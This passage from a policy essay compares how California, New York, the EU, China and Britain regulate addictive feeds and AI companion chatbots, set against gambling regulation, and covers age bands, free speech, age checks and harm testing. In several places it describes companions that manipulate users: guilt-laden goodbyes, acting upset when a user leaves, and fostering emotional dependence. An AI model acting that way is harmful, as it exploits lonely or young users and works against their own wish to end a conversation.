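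NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law as a restriction on free speech. A federal judge blocked the limits on notifications at the end of 2024. In September 2025 an appeals court left the ban on addictive feeds standing, without deciding whether feeds are addictive. It blocked a rule that hid like counts from children by default. The judges thought a feed might count as a company's own speech if its algorithm expressed the company's views, but perhaps not if it only followed users' behaviour. Courts would therefore have to examine each company's algorithm, and Meta, Google and TikTok soon filed their own suits.

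These laws rest on addiction in name, but they work as child-protection laws. An adult who can't stop scrolling gets nothing from them.

### Addictive design under the Digital Services Act

The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, refers in its preamble to interface design that may "stimulate behavioural addictions". Its binding articles are about safety and risk. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), a guide to the legislation, describes Article 28 as a duty on platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks to minors. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the law against these platforms, published guidelines on Article 28. They recommend turning off by default any features that can contribute to excessive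 use.

The European Commission (2026) confirmed to the European Parliament that in February it had preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the law because of its addictive design, which includes infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the algorithm that recommends videos. In April it made a preliminary finding against Meta for failing to deal adequately with the risks of children under 13 using Instagram and Facebook. A company can contest such findings, as TikTok has, before any final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue.

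The Commission's task here is easier than a psychiatrist's would be, because a platform can break the law by failing to examine a risk properly, even if nobody knows how many users it has harmed. The law is about risky design and applies whether or not anyone has a disorder.

The European Parliament has used stronger language. Its *Protection of minors online* (2025), which summarises a resolution passed with 483 votes, reports that one in four young people have "problematic" or "dysfunctional" smartphone use that mirrors addiction. That estimate has the same weakness as other questionnaire-based prevalence figures, and the resolution isn't binding.

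### The EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, short for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". It can become law only if the Parliament and the member states' governments approve it, and they may amend it first.

For the social media and video-sharing services it covers, the proposal sets three age bands:

- Children under 13 generally can't have their own accounts, though guardians could give them access to some video services for young children.
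- Those aged 13 and 14 can have only a limited "mini account", which a parent or guardian sets up and supervises. It restricts features, contacts and screen time.
- Those aged 15 or over can open an account without permission, but the rules on design protect them until they turn 18.

Article 9 bars these services from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire lists as examples autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting, and features that take away a benefit if users don't return regularly.

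That last example is more like gambling than the others because a streak gives the user something to lose, while feeds normally involve no stake. A teenager who has exchanged messages with a friend every day for 300 days may open the app on day 301 only to keep the count going.

Article 9 covers designs "likely" to cause compulsive use, so a company couldn't excuse itself by saying the effect was unintended. This matters for algorithms that learn what holds people's attention without a person specifying it.

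Article 14 deals with AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. In May 2026 the EU still had no legal framework specific to companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted for the European Parliament's research service. Under the proposal, according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, providers would have to:

- avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
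- by default, not use what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it;
- assess the risks before launch and continue to monitor them afterwards, though micro and small companies would be exempt from the monitoring.

A social network, video service or game couldn't switch on a built-in chatbot automatically or display it prominently, and would have to make opting out easy.

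LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that the proposal would bring fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue, investigations that finish within 90 days and independent audits of new products. The largest platforms would pay a fee towards their supervision. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, described the proposal as "reversing the burden of proof", because platforms would have to show that their services are safe.

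The three age bands do not cover AI companions, for which the Commission relies on parental controls instead. The European Parliament had wanted companions included. In *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*, it called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree.

Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, questions this choice with a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40 percent said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents put the figure at 26 percent. Only 32 percent of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with AI. Parents who don't know their child uses a chatbot are unlikely to set up its controls.

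In the same survey, 59 percent of teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45 percent for general-purpose AI. Galissaire rightly warns against reading this as evidence of addiction, since most people could also say they watch more television than they would like.

Article 9 of the proposal covers compulsive use and Article 14 covers emotional dependence, but both protect only children. The EU's AI Act protects adults too. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's guidelines recognise that chatbots can foster emotional dependency in children and that harm can build up over time, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*. But "significant harm" is a high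 threshold, and *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards "feeble".

### The slot-machine rule that California dropped

California's law on AI companions, SB 243, originally included a rule against the kind of variable-ratio reward schedule used in slot machines. The March 2025 version required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from encouraging more engagement or giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The California Senate Judiciary Committee said the rule responded to the addictive nature of these conversations, and a later analysis for the California Legislature called the reward pattern a "variable reinforcement schedule".

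The rule was still in the 3 July version of the bill, but not in the final version of 4 September. The Assembly's amendments significantly narrowed the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), which gives no reason for removing the rule. It quotes an objection from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that the rule restricted speech and that addiction to chatbots wasn't clearly serious enough to justify restricting what adults could experience. Technology and business groups also opposed the bill. These objections may well explain the rule's removal, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

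The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics praised the rule in April as a protection against compulsive use. By September, the branch no longer appeared on the list of the bill's supporters.

The first half of the rule probably targeted the wrong mechanism, because AI companions reward their users reliably. It is also unclear what the rule would have banned, since a chatbot's answers always vary and a user may enjoy some more than others. The second half was more useful because it could have stopped the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues studied. The amendment removed both halves.

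### What California and New York now require

SB 243 passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 1, became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. Companies must have a procedure to prevent companions from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and warn that companions may not suit some minors.

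A company that knows a user is a minor must also tell him that he is talking to an AI and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. During a continuing conversation, it must remind him "at least every three hours" to take a break, according to the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

Vasiliu's patient with five virtual lovers spent around two hours a day with them. A teenager with the same habit might never see a reminder that appears only after three hours. Someone who chats for 20 minutes at a time, 12 times a day, might not see one either, depending on how a company decides when a conversation has ended.

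Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a court counted each missed reminder as a separate violation, 50 of them would cost a company at least $50,000. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they have referred users to crisis services. These figures won't measure how many users are dependent, and a rise could mean either that more users are in distress or that the company has become better at noticing them.

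New York's companion law took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025. According to Rijo, the law covers a system only if it remembers earlier sessions to personalise its replies, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. California's definition is broader, covering systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A company might escape New York's law by removing its product's memory, even if lonely people kept talking to it every night.

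New York, like California, requires AI companion operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. New York operators must also remind users, adults as well as children, at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither state's companion law depends on addiction. California legislators often discussed it, but the law they passed mainly addresses suicide, deception and sexual material. This focus reflects the cases that prompted the law, especially the death of Sewell Setzer.

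### China's draft and other proposals

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that go further in trying to detect dependence. They cover AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up would tell the user to take a break.

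The draft forbids companies from designing products to addict users, control them psychologically or replace their social contact. Companies would have to let users leave a companion easily and could not obstruct them, which would rule out manipulative replies when users say goodbye. Children would need a guardian's consent to use an emotional companion, and guardians could limit how long they use it.

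This draft is based more directly on addiction and dependence than the American laws are, and it covers adults. Companies would have to make a judgement that researchers can't yet make reliably, so a company that assessed millions of people would probably flag many who had no problem. The company would also need to monitor users' emotions continuously.

Britain's plans are closer to ordinary child protection. The government wants to bar under-18s from chatbot features for sexually explicit interaction, and Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* quotes a promise to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on chatbots more widely. The law firm CMS reports criticism that a ban on sexual or romantic chatbots could miss general companion apps that foster emotional dependency.

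A US Senate committee approved four bills on addictive design and chatbots in August 2026, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless".

### What these laws share with gambling regulation

The table compares these laws and proposals with the main tools used to regulate gambling. "Copied" means that a similar rule exists or is being considered, whether or not its drafters were thinking of gambling.

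| Gambling tool | Feeds | AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to operate | Missing | Missing |
| Minimum age | Copied (EU proposal) | Partly copied: parental controls (EU proposal) or consent (Chinese draft) |
| Limits on stakes | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Limits on losses | No equivalent; daily time limits come closest | No equivalent; daily time limits come closest |
| Limits on design | Copied (EU proposal) | Partly copied (EU proposal, Chinese draft) |
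| Reminders during use | Partly copied: breaks in endless feeds (EU proposal) | Copied (California, New York, Chinese draft) |
| Limits on marketing | Partly copied: notifications | Partly copied: no prominent display inside other services (EU proposal) |
| Self-exclusion across companies | Missing | Missing |
| Duty to help customers at risk | Missing | Partly copied: suicide (California, New York); dependence (Chinese draft) |
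| Levy for treatment and research | Missing | Missing |

The lack of self-exclusion is surprising, because it would be one of the easier tools to defend. A law could let someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app lock their account for six months. This would not restrict anyone else or require anyone to decide whether the person was addicted.

Making the lock work across companies would be harder. Britain's scheme for gamblers works across companies because licensed sites check who their customers are. Rijo cites a count of 4,346 AI companion apps, and many of their operators don't know their users' names.

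### Free speech

In the United States, a law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny. The government must have a compelling reason for the law and must restrict no more speech than necessary. The EFF argued that the reward rule in SB 243 would fail this test.

Weak evidence of addiction could have its greatest legal effect here. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies the state relied on showed correlation rather than causation. Most research on chatbot addiction has the same limitation. If a state justified restricting companions mainly by calling them addictive, a court could demand better evidence than researchers now have.

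One reply is that the law can regulate a product's design without regulating what anyone says. This argument works fairly well for autoplay and midnight notifications, which a state can restrict regardless of their content. It works less well for companions, whose design consists largely of words. A rule that stops a chatbot from saying it will be lonely without the user may be sensible, but it restricts a particular message.

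Narrow rules are more likely to survive a free-speech challenge. A ban on AI companions pressuring users to stay after they say goodbye would restrict very little speech, and a state could support it with a randomised experiment. Consumer law already restricts misleading statements by companies, which may include an AI companion's claim that it will suffer if the user leaves.

### When attachment becomes dependence

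Roeingh points out that the proposed KIDS Act restricts designs that turn companionship into dependency but doesn't ban companionship itself. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described it more broadly, saying that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. The proposal doesn't define when a child's attachment to a chatbot becomes a dependency, and Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

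Vague terms are common in law, and courts and regulators clarify them over time. Companies have long had to avoid "negligence" without a complete list of negligent acts. But a company facing a possible fine of 6 percent of revenue may respond to an unclear rule by making its chatbot cold to every child, including those who would benefit from a kind one.

Regulators could reduce this problem by naming particular bot behaviours. Roeingh's examples are a bot that acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or pulls the child away from other people. Researchers can check for these in transcripts, much as De Freitas and colleagues checked how six apps responded to a goodbye. A rule of this kind wouldn't require anyone to determine whether a given child has become dependent, which is much harder.

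### Testing for slow harm

Some harms may come from the relationship as a whole. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises to always be there. No single message looks harmful, but after several months she might rely on it instead of her friends. A company can't detect this by testing the chatbot for a week before launch.

A company could test the effects of a new feature by releasing it gradually. For example, it could give a new memory feature to some users, chosen at random, and withhold it from others for six months. It could then compare how much the two groups use the app at night, how many people try to quit and return, and how lonely they say they are. The company wouldn't need to expose more people to the feature than it would have anyway.

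Large companies have enough users to detect even rare harm. In the earlier example, where a chatbot made 1 percent of its users much lonelier, a trial needed about 157,000 people in each group. Character.AI has over 20 million monthly users, so two such groups would be less than 2 percent of them. The company would still have to persuade enough people to answer questions about loneliness. Outsiders would also need to check the analysis, because the company would have a strong interest in finding no harm.

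Small companies couldn't do this, and the KIDS Act would exempt them from monitoring after launch. That exemption could cover much of the market. According to figures Rijo cites, 337 companion apps were earning money in mid-2025, and the top tenth took 89 percent of the revenue. Regulators or universities could pool data from many small apps, though this would mean sharing some very private information.

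The KIDS Act limits memory, which avoids the need to test that feature. But Roeingh notes that memory can also protect a child, for instance if she mentioned suicide the night before. The Act's safety exception allows for this, but companies have to work out how a chatbot can store the fact that she was suicidal without also storing that she was lonely.

### Lonely users, and adults

Any rule that makes AI companions less engaging may also make them less comforting. A housebound widow, for example, may greatly value a chatbot that remembers her late husband's name. In *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys weigh reported benefits for loneliness and mental health against the suicides and other serious harms that people have linked to companions.

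Trials have found little lasting benefit from AI companions, so most people would probably lose less than this objection implies. People with nobody else to talk to might lose more. They could lose a lot if companions were banned from remembering past conversations, but would lose almost nothing if companions were banned from manipulating users who try to say goodbye.

The KIDS Act avoids this drawback for adults by not covering them. But adults can have the same problems, as Vasiliu's 50-year-old patient did. Gambling law keeps children out, and it also protects adults with stake limits and self-exclusion. It is understandable that legislators start with children, because children have less self-control and can't be expected to judge the risks, and courts generally allow more regulation on their behalf. These reasons justify stricter rules for children, but they don't justify leaving adults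 with no protection against manipulation.

### Age checks

Rules for minors require some way of telling who is a minor. SB 243 applies its stricter duties only when a company knows a user is a minor, which avoids forcing anyone to show identification but also gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

Checking everyone's age also creates a privacy risk. *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (Mullin, 2026), published by the EFF, criticises an American bill that shares its name with the EU proposal. A longer extract on Techdirt argues that companies facing legal risk will check ages across their whole platforms, reducing privacy and people's ability to go online without revealing sensitive data. The industry group CCIA Europe told Reuters that the data collected under the EU proposal would attract criminals. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that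 hackers might have obtained the identity photographs of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them in to prove their age.

The Commission's answer is an app that confirms a user is old enough without telling the platform who he is. If the app works as intended, it would remove much of the danger, but it wouldn't stop a 12-year-old from borrowing an older brother's phone. LaCasse reports that Australia's online safety regulator found teenagers getting around the country's social media ban fairly easily.

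The KIDS Act's design rules are easier to apply without identifying users, because they protect everyone the company hasn't established is an adult. A company that didn't want to check ages could give every user the safer version. The age bands for social media accounts don't allow this, so they worsen the privacy problem more than the design rules do.

### Regulating the design without claiming addiction

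Legislators could avoid the dispute over addiction by restricting designs that experiments have shown to work against users, and by requiring companies to measure harm. Some people on both sides of the regulation debate already favour parts of this approach. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, considers existing EU law insufficient for companions and proposes regulating their design through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission is preparing. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in American states. She opposes blanket bans and age verification but accepts "targeted safeguards" against documented harms.

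A law could, for example, forbid AI companions from making users feel guilty, withholding information to keep them there or ignoring them when they indicate they want to leave. An inspector could test an app in an afternoon by saying goodbye to it 200 times. The rule would protect adults without requiring age checks. It would still be a good rule if psychiatrists decided that nobody is addicted to AI companions, because people should be able to end a conversation when they want to.

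Regulators could also apply this approach to feeds by requiring a stopping point after a set time, testing different versions on randomly chosen users, and keeping the one that helps people stop when they had planned to. These tests would provide better evidence than New York or California had when they called every personalised feed addictive.

A measure of harm would have to include more than time spent. A company could ask a random sample of users each month whether they had tried and failed to cut down, had lost sleep, or wished they had used the product less. It could publish the answers with its figures for night-time use, and an independent auditor could check both. A regulator could then act if one app's numbers were much worse than those of similar apps, as gambling regulators do when a company ignores customers who are losing heavily.

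Rules against particular tricks don't address the risk that an honest, kind and always available AI companion could lead someone to give up on other people. The chatbot might never pressure him to stay, and he might say he has no wish to leave. Legislators would then have to decide whether to protect an adult from something he values, which they couldn't settle by measuring the design's effects.
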